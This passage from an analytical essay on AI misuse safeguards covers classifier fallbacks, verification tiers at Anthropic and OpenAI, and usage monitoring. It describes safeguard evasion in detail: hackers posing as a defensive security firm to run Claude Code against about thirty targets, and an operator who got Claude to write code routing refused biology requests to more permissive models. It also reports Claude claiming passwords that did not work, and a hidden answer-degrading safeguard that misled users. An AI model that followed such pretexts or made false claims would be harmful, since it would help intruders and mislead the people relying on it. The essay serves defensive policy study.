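A fallback is only as safe as the weaker model, though. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across its cybersecurity tests, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The company concluded that Fable gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. Opus 4.8 could still be misused, but its class of models has its own restrictions, which block requests for ransomware, for example, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. A request that Fable passes to Opus may therefore be blocked a second time.

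The choice of fallback model also needs regular review. A more capable fallback gives honest users better answers when their requests are wrongly flagged, but it also gives attackers more help. Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, but on most interfaces it still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8.

Answering a request and keeping a record of it works well when one answer gives little uplift and a pattern of requests would reveal more. It works poorly for a weapon recipe, because the provider can't take the answer back.

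Verification provides information about the user that no classifier can get from the request. In June, Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity abilities only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. Anthropic runs a similar scheme and, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, aims to decide applications for the lowest level of access within two days. That wait is reasonable for someone who does security work every week, but not for a programmer whose session has just stopped because of a single false alarm.

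Another way to restrict users is to give them only a finished result. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can direct the model. A customer who can receive only a security alert or a software patch has much less opportunity to misuse the model. This works for tasks with a standard result, but wouldn't help a researcher who needs to ask follow-up questions.

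### Which security tasks Fable 5 blocks

After the June suspension, Anthropic published the categories behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. Here, an exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water supplies, tampering with logs | Blocks |
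| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Blocks |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Aims to allow, with some false alarms |

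Anthropic monitors more than one of these categories. It also analyses usage afterwards, as an extra layer behind the classifiers, so a request that gets an immediate answer may still contribute to a later investigation.

The boundary between the first two categories depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding activity from security software, but Anthropic judges that these help attackers far more. High-risk dual-use tasks are part of a security professional's daily work. Anthropic says their legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The classifier lacks that information, so Anthropic says it will block these tasks until it can better limit access to known good actors.

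The rule about finding flaws was hard to apply because it depended on whether other models could find the same flaw, which nobody can reliably tell from a request to check some code. Fable 5.1 instead goes by the form of the code, which is easier to see. It lets anyone look for flaws in source code (the text programmers write) but blocks the same search in compiled programs (the form computers run). Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't.

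A classifier can easily detect which kind of code it receives, so this rule should be much easier to apply consistently. The rule is still only a rough guide to purpose, because a company may have good reason to check a product it bought without source code, and attackers can download open-source code.

Fable 5.1 still passes requests for exploits and penetration testing to an Opus model. The 60% improvement Anthropic announced is the average drop it expected in cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. In the company's own test, the new classifier also flagged essentially all the harmful examples. This test result is better evidence than Anthropic published for the biology rewrite, although a fixed set of examples can't show how the classifier handles attackers who adapt to it.

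The earlier false alarms affected people the rules were supposed to protect. When Fable 5 launched, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the model had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

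Some confusion remained in October. Another version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, although the July list had classed taking malware apart as benign.

### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5 notified users when it fell back to another model on a biology or cybersecurity question. At launch, it also had a safeguard that gave no notice. According to the system card passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at helping with frontier language model development, such as designing the systems that train the models or the chips they run on. Instead of switching models, the safeguard would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations or make small changes to its weights.

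Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those organisations could still have been large. The limit would have affected about 30% of their traffic if they sent an average amount, and probably a smaller share if they were heavy users.

Anthropic set the limit because recent models could speed up the development of their successors. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. It argued that enforcing the ban with a safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

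Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this justification "pretty science-fiction", but later evidence gives it some support. The evaluation group METR tested Mythos 5.1 and expected it to speed up AI researchers noticeably, though not to automate projects lasting several weeks (Anthropic). Still, a reason to limit help with AI research doesn't by itself justify hiding the limit.

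Keeping a limit secret has one practical advantage. An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows the classifier has fired and can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. If the limit is hidden, the attacker can't easily tell which answers to trust and may waste weeks on a poor design.

When a safeguard degrades answers without telling the user, an honest researcher who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the safeguard or an ordinary model error caused it, so they don't know to try another model. They also can't report false alarms, which the provider needs to know about to improve the classifier. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

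On 11 June, two days after the launch, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic was withdrawing the policy. Under the revised rule, Fable 5 refuses these requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user in either case.

The visible fallback was a better arrangement. It still withholds the stronger model's help, which was the aim of the limit, and it lets honest users see what has happened. Anthropic gave up the chance to mislead people trying to evade the rule. That chance might be worth keeping against someone building a weapon, but it is hard to justify for a safeguard that would also have misled legitimate AI researchers.

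*Behold Mythos!* objects even to the visible version. It compares the rule to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write software that competes with Microsoft's, and argues that users should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose. The comparison is fair about Anthropic's commercial interest, since the rule hinders its competitors whether or not it makes anyone safer. It is weaker on risk, because Windows doesn't help design a more powerful successor to itself. A notice lets customers see when Anthropic applies the rule and choose another provider, but Anthropic still decides which AI research counts as dangerous.

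## Verifying users and widening what they may do

Wybitul argued in 2025 that access controls would solve the dual-use problem once they were based on verified facts about the user. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programmes that gave vetted users more access than the public had.

### A credential for each category

In Wybitul's scheme, the system refuses dual-use requests by default, and users unlock them one category at a time by proving something about themselves. The provider works with experts in each field to sort sensitive knowledge by subject and risk, then chooses a credential for each category. He gives this example for the biology of pathogens:

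| Risk | Example | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

Suppose the vaccine researcher asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A classifier places the model's answer in the high-risk category, and the system checks whether the account has a biosafety certificate on file. The researcher gets the answer if it does, and otherwise the system displays which certificate would unlock it.

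The categories have to be finer than most official lists, which rank whole organisms or compounds. Wybitul would divide work on a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the specialised equipment. Experts would rate each part by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes. An attacker who used decomposition would need a credential for each sensitive part. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by listing the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

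The identity check in the table costs under $2 per user and establishes little more than a name. Wybitul expects it to deter some people and to help investigators after an incident. The table's other credential, a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens, shows that someone outside the AI company has examined the holder's training.

The system's response also depends on the classifier's confidence. When confidence is high, the system refuses and tells the user which credential is missing. In borderline cases, it can let the model answer but keep fuller records and review the text before the user sees it. It can also tighten the limits on users who repeatedly break the rules.

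Wybitul used a hypothetical rule that required verification for anything to do with pathogens to estimate how many people a very crude version would inconvenience. He took a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, already grouped by topic, and added up those in topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "bacteria" or "infect". They made up 0.85% of all the conversations. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

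He treats 0.85% as an upper limit because a real rule would be narrower, but the estimate is rough. His word fragments included "neuro", which has little to do with pathogens, while a question about viruses in a conversation filed under homework would not count. The data also leave out business customers, who probably include more professional biologists. Virologists would need the credential for nearly everything they asked.

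Much of the proposal is untested. Wybitul acknowledged that nobody had shown a classifier could sort answers into risk categories like these. He also sketched a model with a separate module for each category, in which activating the virology module would trigger the credential check. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the virology knowledge. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues built in 2026 are a partial test of this idea, but much of the restricted knowledge stayed in the shared weights.

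### What a credential is worth

Wybitul argues that verification is a clear improvement where a provider already refuses a request, because honest users can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. This argument assumes that the check is strict enough to stop nearly all attackers, and the earlier cost example shows how much depends on that assumption.

In the example, one sender in a thousand is malicious, answering an attacker does $1,000,000 of harm, refusing an honest user costs $100, and blocking everyone costs an average of $99.90 per request. Now suppose that 90% of honest users can show a credential, and so can 5% of malicious ones. If the provider answers only the holders, the average cost has two parts:

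- attackers with a credential: 0.001 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50.00
- honest users without one: 0.999 × 0.10 × $100 = $9.99

The total is $59.99, about 40% less than the cost of blocking everyone, and the cost to honest users falls to a tenth of what it was. But this rule lets through one in twenty attackers, while the complete block let through none.

With *h* for the share of honest users who can show a credential and *a* for the share of malicious ones, and the other letters as before, the formula is:

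average cost = *a* × *pH* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)*B*

An attacker who can't qualify may steal a login, rent one or persuade a holder to pass on the answers. Each of these raises *a*, and every extra percentage point adds $10 to the average cost:

| Malicious users who can show a credential | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| 1% | $19.99 |
| 5% | $59.99 |
| 9% | $99.99 |
| 20% | $209.99 |

At 9%, the whole gain has gone. At 20%, the provider would do better to ignore the credential and block everyone.

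A good fallback makes it harder to justify giving credential holders the stronger model. If getting a weaker model's answer leaves a flagged user only $20 worse off, and the weaker model is no use to an attacker, sending everyone to the fallback costs $19.98 per request. Giving credential holders the stronger model would then cost about $52. It would cost less than the fallback only if fewer than about 1.8% of attackers could get a credential.

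The possible harm matters even more. If an attack would do a billion dollars of damage instead of a million, and refusals again cost $100, verification is worthwhile only if fewer than one attacker in 11,000 can get through. An identity check is very unlikely to be that reliable, which is a good reason to keep the most dangerous help blocked for everyone, even people with excellent credentials.

The 5% is invented, and Wybitul does not estimate the real figure, which depends on what a programme checks and how well it protects the accounts it approves.

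### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release, so it began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave the model to about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and then to about 40 more organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers get priority in later rounds.

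*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the partners had by then found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws. This is good evidence that the model helped defenders, although a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. It also suggests what an intruder with the same access could find.

Some outsiders apparently gained access to Mythos Preview. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), recounts that a group on the chat service Discord guessed the model's web address and used a contractor's access. The post is a weak source for the details, but the route is plausible. The contractor had already passed Anthropic's vetting, so nobody in the group had to.

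The Cyber Verification Program takes applications from a much wider group. Since October it has had three tiers, which Anthropic describes as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
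| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a reason the tier below is not enough |
| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications and proof of recent client work. Larger firms can show an industry accreditation. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

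Other conditions rely on what applicants say about themselves. Organisations attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use, and applicants for Defense Access describe their own work. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. This ties the account to a real person, but a criminal who has a passport and no criminal record could pass.

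Several rules make stolen or shared access less useful. Defense Access currently requires API keys (codes that let software use an account) to expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December, it will not allow API keys at all. If a Red Team organisation exceeds its 75 places, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Members also need separate approval before they use the model for clients, which makes it harder to rent out an approved account.

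Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage, the mass destruction of data or devices, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme does not change the biology safeguards. Anthropic warns members that classifiers may still block some permitted work. Its description of the programme does not include the number of members. Glasswing's members move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

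The Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research and development, and leaves all other safeguards in place. As of September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but had not published how many there were or what evidence they had to provide. At the time, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

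Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the newest version is open only to vetted users, through the two verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. On a set of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Applying for access would therefore mainly benefit people whose daily work the classifiers block, and scientists outside the restricted subjects would gain very little.

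### OpenAI's programmes

From the start, OpenAI opened its security models to many more people than Anthropic did. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to expand Trusted Access for Cyber from a limited group to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. A larger programme helps more honest defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more people to bribe.

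OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* shows the standard model declining to write an exploit for a known software flaw and offering a scanner to detect the flaw instead. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

In August, OpenAI added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives access to the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity classifiers around it. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, develop exploits and refuse less. Approved individuals and organisations can join either tier. OpenAI checks their identity, requires legal attestations, restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to sign in with a hardware security key, which a thief would have to take physically.

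The two tiers unlock very different amounts. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as ones for bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
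| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself still refused them. OpenAI had to train another model to change that. Blue may still be useful for malware analysis, code review and the similar tasks OpenAI intends it for, since the test consists of the most offensive kinds of work.

The results also show how useful a stolen Red account would be. In one of OpenAI's examples, the request is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts browser cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three versions refused. A tester might need such a program to demonstrate a weakness, but a thief could use it to take over someone's accounts.

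OpenAI also lets approved partners build its Blue or Red models into security products and services for their own customers, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports partnerships with 16 major security vendors. Anthropic is stricter. It accepts applications for services whose customers see only finished work, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI's arrangement reaches more defenders, including those who would never apply for access themselves, but it also makes OpenAI rely partly on its partners to choose their customers carefully.

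OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released to the public on 17 November, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In September, OpenAI had let the public use the first Astra model for tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit writing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to give the advanced abilities first to a group of testers and later to Daybreak Blue members. For specialised work, defenders can now apply through Daybreak for GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses a danger that verifying users can't, since an agent may go beyond what an honest user has permitted.

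OpenAI accepts only organisations for its biology access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, public health and supervised teaching. An approved organisation can use OpenAI's main models only for the work in its application. OpenAI gives access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology, through a separate route. The application page doesn't state how many members either route has.

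### People who can't get a credential

Leaving out honest users is unfair to them and can undo the benefit of verification. In the worked example, 90% of honest users had a credential. If only 40% could get one, the cost to the rest would rise to $59.94 per request. Adding the $50 of harm from attackers would bring the total to about $110, more than the cost of blocking everyone. The programme has to reach about half of the honest users to break even, and those it misses bear all the remaining cost of refusals.

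An independent researcher who hunts for software flaws can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not the tier for writing exploits, however good their record. Anthropic can argue that an organisation supervises its staff and controls their devices, and that a person working alone can't offer equally convincing safeguards. That seems right for tests on a power grid, but it is less persuasive for ordinary exploit work, because OpenAI admits individuals to Daybreak Red and asks them to use hardware keys.

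Cost can also exclude users. Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan, and the higher tiers require professional qualifications, managed devices and background checks that a small laboratory or volunteer project may not be able to afford. Wybitul concedes that certificates don't exist in every country and suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime. Such reviews are slow, and Anthropic already takes longer than its two-week target for Red Team applications because of high demand.

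Foreign researchers' access depends on a government as well as a company. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for its top tier with the US government, and the two are working to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, criticised this kind of dependence after a US order in June cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that restrictions will push other countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones. If that happens, some users that a provider could have checked will move to models that nobody can monitor. The effect on safety may be small, since most of those users are honest, but the provider will have no way to notice the ones who aren't.

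### Who decides, and on what grounds

RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers, such as vetting experts and controlling the setting in which they work. But it objects on grounds of accountability, asking who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for people who are denied access.

Anthropic has since answered part of this. A testing firm can now look up which documents it needs for each tier, and an applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that one while the review continues. But meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval. In October, Anthropic also listed broader grounds for rejecting an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but they leave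 so much to judgement that an applicant in another country can't predict the result.

A company has some reason to keep the details of its verification process private, because an attacker could use a complete checklist to prepare a false application. This justifies secrecy about how staff detect forged documents, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell a university why it was turned down when its identity is beyond doubt.

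Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days with better evidence. That helps someone who sent the wrong document, but it isn't an appeal, because the same company decides again under the same rules. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers that necessary for safety, security or its business. A provider that suspects an attack has to act before any hearing, but it could then give the customer a written reason and have someone uninvolved in the decision review it.

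Leaving these decisions to private companies has advantages, because they know what their models can do, can see how customers use them, and can decide a simple case within days. But they also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2, while it decides which other security companies may build on the same model. Nothing suggests that it has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but a rival it did refuse would have no independent body to appeal to.

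Government involvement brings a different risk, which RUSI calls capture. A company that negotiates alone with its government has little power to resist demands about whom to admit, especially when it also wants government contracts. RUSI recommends shared standards across the industry, which each company could cite when refusing a demand. The standards would also help applicants, who currently have to satisfy each provider separately. Common standards for identity and laboratory credentials seem achievable, since much of the evidence already comes from public registers and professional bodies. Agreeing on which countries or customers to trust would be much harder.

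### Approved users who misuse their access

A virologist's biosafety certificate stays valid even if they become angry with their employer, fall into debt or come under pressure from a foreign government.

OpenAI's biology programme asks customers to watch their own staff. Under its terms, an organisation confirms that it has ways to report misconduct, reviews who has access, divides up sensitive duties and names a person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. An employer may well notice trouble that no AI company could see, such as a colleague working alone at night on an unapproved project. Relying on employers works badly if the responsible person is the one misusing the model, or if the whole organisation is a front.

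Capping the number of approved users reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove it. If 200 organisations each filled the 75 places that Anthropic's Red Team tier allows, 15,000 people would have access. If one in 10,000 of them turned malicious, there would be one or two attackers with legitimate accounts and far fewer restrictions than the public. Both companies therefore monitor approved users, and Anthropic normally requires them to accept data retention.

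The companies have published little about how well these programmes keep the wrong people out. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that evaluations of biological risk have focused on the standard public versions of models and covered trusted access programmes less consistently. It puts evaluating these programmes first among its five priorities. OpenAI left a similar gap in cybersecurity when it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users in August. It had tested the model's hacking abilities but postponed the system card with further evaluations.

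Evaluators need to test the version that approved users will get. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers off, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while versions with the full safeguards refused them all. OpenAI corrected the model, and the updated version refused every request even without the classifiers. Without that correction, a programme that lifted the classifiers for its members would have given them a model that rarely refused these requests, and a test of the public version alone would have missed the problem.

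Such tests measure what an attacker could do after gaining access. A provider could estimate how many attackers would gain access by hiring testers to apply with forged documents, buy access from a member or take over an approved account. The testers' success rate would roughly replace the invented 5%.

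## Detecting misuse from patterns of use

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps. In two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and that no exchange showed the deception or the payments.

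Usage monitoring can catch misuse like this because it covers many requests, sessions or accounts at once. It also applies to the vetted members of trusted access programmes, and to anyone who has stolen their logins.

### From one flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with individual signals, such as a request whose classifier score is too low to justify blocking it but high enough to record. The system can also record refusals, or a burst of requests that arrives faster than anyone could type. One such signal is weak evidence of misuse, since a computer security student might produce it every week.

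A language model can then summarise each session in a few lines, including the user's apparent goal. The summaries can expose a task that the user has split into harmless-looking parts, as the earlier experiments with conversation monitors showed.

Attackers can also spread the parts over several accounts, so the provider looks for links between accounts. Every kind of link has innocent explanations too:

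| Link between accounts | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment card | One person behind several accounts | A family or a small firm |
| Same network address | Operators in one place, or a service that resells access | A university or a popular VPN |
| Activity at the same moments | One program running all the accounts | Colleagues in one office |
| Same wording | A shared script | A prompt copied from a public guide |

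Several weak links between accounts or websites can together be convincing evidence that one operator runs them. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, but the program behind them always requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions. A French advertising agency ran about 70 supposedly independent news sites. The sites shared the same hosting set-up, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

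Human investigators then look for evidence outside the platform. They may find that a website belongs to a known company, or that a journalist named on it doesn't exist. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information.

The provider has to match its response to the strength of the evidence. A warning may be enough for someone who has misunderstood a rule. If Anthropic sees signs that an account is reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the user doesn't provide it. A ban works best when it covers all linked accounts at once, because otherwise the operator can switch to another one. In serious cases, the provider can also alert victims, other AI companies or the authorities.

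### Summaries of millions of conversations

A large provider's staff can't read a summary of every session. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio, which groups conversations so that analysts can study them in bulk:

1. A language model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups notes with similar meanings, much as the cross-account monitor by Brown and colleagues groups requests.
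3. A language model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad subject and move down to narrower ones.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, it discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, so that a description can't identify one person. This can also hide a lone attacker whose project resembles nobody else's. Clio is better at finding many accounts that do the same thing. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that wrote search engine spam with near-identical prompts, although the individual conversations looked harmless. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with its classifiers' flags and found false alarms, including questions about combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.

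In 2025 Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. A model summarises each session, then summarises the summaries into an overview of usage. A reviewer reads the overview and opens the sessions behind anything suspicious. Clicking on one advertisement is harmless, but an overview showing thousands of such clicks suggests fraud. But every summary drops detail, and if the first one leaves out the only odd request in a long session, no later stage can recover it.

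OpenAI and Google have published less about how they detect misuse. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. For Gemini, Google uses classifiers, builds protections into the model and disables malicious accounts. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps organisations after a break-in. Mandiant's staff can sometimes see what an attacker did to a victim, which is evidence most AI companies lack because they see mainly what the attacker asked for.

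As with verification, some secrecy about the details is reasonable. But without error rates, outsiders can't tell how many honest people these systems flag.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose a service has one malicious account for every 100,000 honest ones, so that any account starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 of being malicious. Suppose also that each flagged event is 20 times likelier to come from a malicious user than from an honest one. If the events are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 20:

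odds after *n* events = 20ⁿ / 100,000

| Flagged events | Odds of being malicious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1 to 250 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1 to 12.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

Odds of 1.6 to 1 equal a probability of about 62% (1.6 divided by 2.6). Four events that mean almost nothing individually are together a good reason to investigate an account, but not yet to ban it automatically, because about 38 of every 100 accounts with four events would belong to honest people.

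Even 62% is probably far too high. The calculation assumes that an honest user who has set off one flag is no more likely than any other honest user to set off another. In practice, some honest users set off flags repeatedly. A malware researcher, for example, may set off the same classifier every working day for the same innocent reason.

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 honest users are malware analysts who trigger flags exactly as often as the attacker does. The first flag is still almost 20 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an average honest user. But each further flag mostly rules out ordinary users and leaves the analysts, who outnumber the attacker by 100 to 1. After four flags, the probability that the account is malicious is just under 1%, and more flags of this kind will never raise it to 1%.

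A different kind of evidence can distinguish an attacker from an analyst. Suppose the account also shares a payment card with a banned account, and such a link is 500 times more likely for an attacker than for an analyst. The odds that the user is an attacker then rise from about 1:100 to about 5:1, a probability of 83%. An investigator learns more from one fact about the account's connections than from a tenth suspicious question. Verifying the user's job also helps, because it explains flags the investigator would otherwise spend time on.

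### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had directed Claude Code at about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests, and they divided the intrusions into small technical tasks. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People stepped in only for a few decisions, such as whether to move from scanning to breaking in.

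AI CERTs reports that Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps. At its busiest, it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

A security tester might send any one of the requests. But testers normally work for a client who has agreed to the test, and few would be attacking thirty unrelated clients on several continents at machine speed. Only someone who looks at the requests together can see that pattern.

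Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets. Monitoring probably prevented further intrusions, but not the first ones. Most of this account comes from Anthropic alone, and AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because it had little independent validation.

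Others copied the campaign after it was exposed. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software such as PentAGI, a framework for automated hacking, now provides much of what the 2025 group had to build itself.

### Four cases from Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. The cases differ greatly in how they were discovered and how far they had progressed by then.

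| Case | What revealed it | What had already happened | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for virus research | A blocked request | A hidden platform was serving dozens of scientists | The operator returned within days |
| Attacks on European political groups | Not published | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Not published | The platform was in use | The platform kept running |
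| Russian propaganda on Central African radio | A tip from outside investigators | Daily broadcasts | The operator lost the account |

In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could help vaccine developers, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that hid its users' locations and used a zero data retention service to conceal what they asked. The platform's developers already had a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused.

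Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network. Within weeks the operator had resumed developing the platform, using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform now routed biology questions to more permissive models before they reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the routing code because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The research also continued, and Claude edited documents that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

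The classifier worked in this case, blocking every exchange about the original application. But only the investigation revealed the platform and its other customers, and the ban delayed them for a few days.

One French-speaking activist carried out the attacks on political groups over a month, using only stolen API keys. A program switched between the keys so that the activist's requests mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners. The activist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. At one of them, AI agents copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then combined stolen data from many sources into a hidden website where anyone could look up members of a political movement by name.

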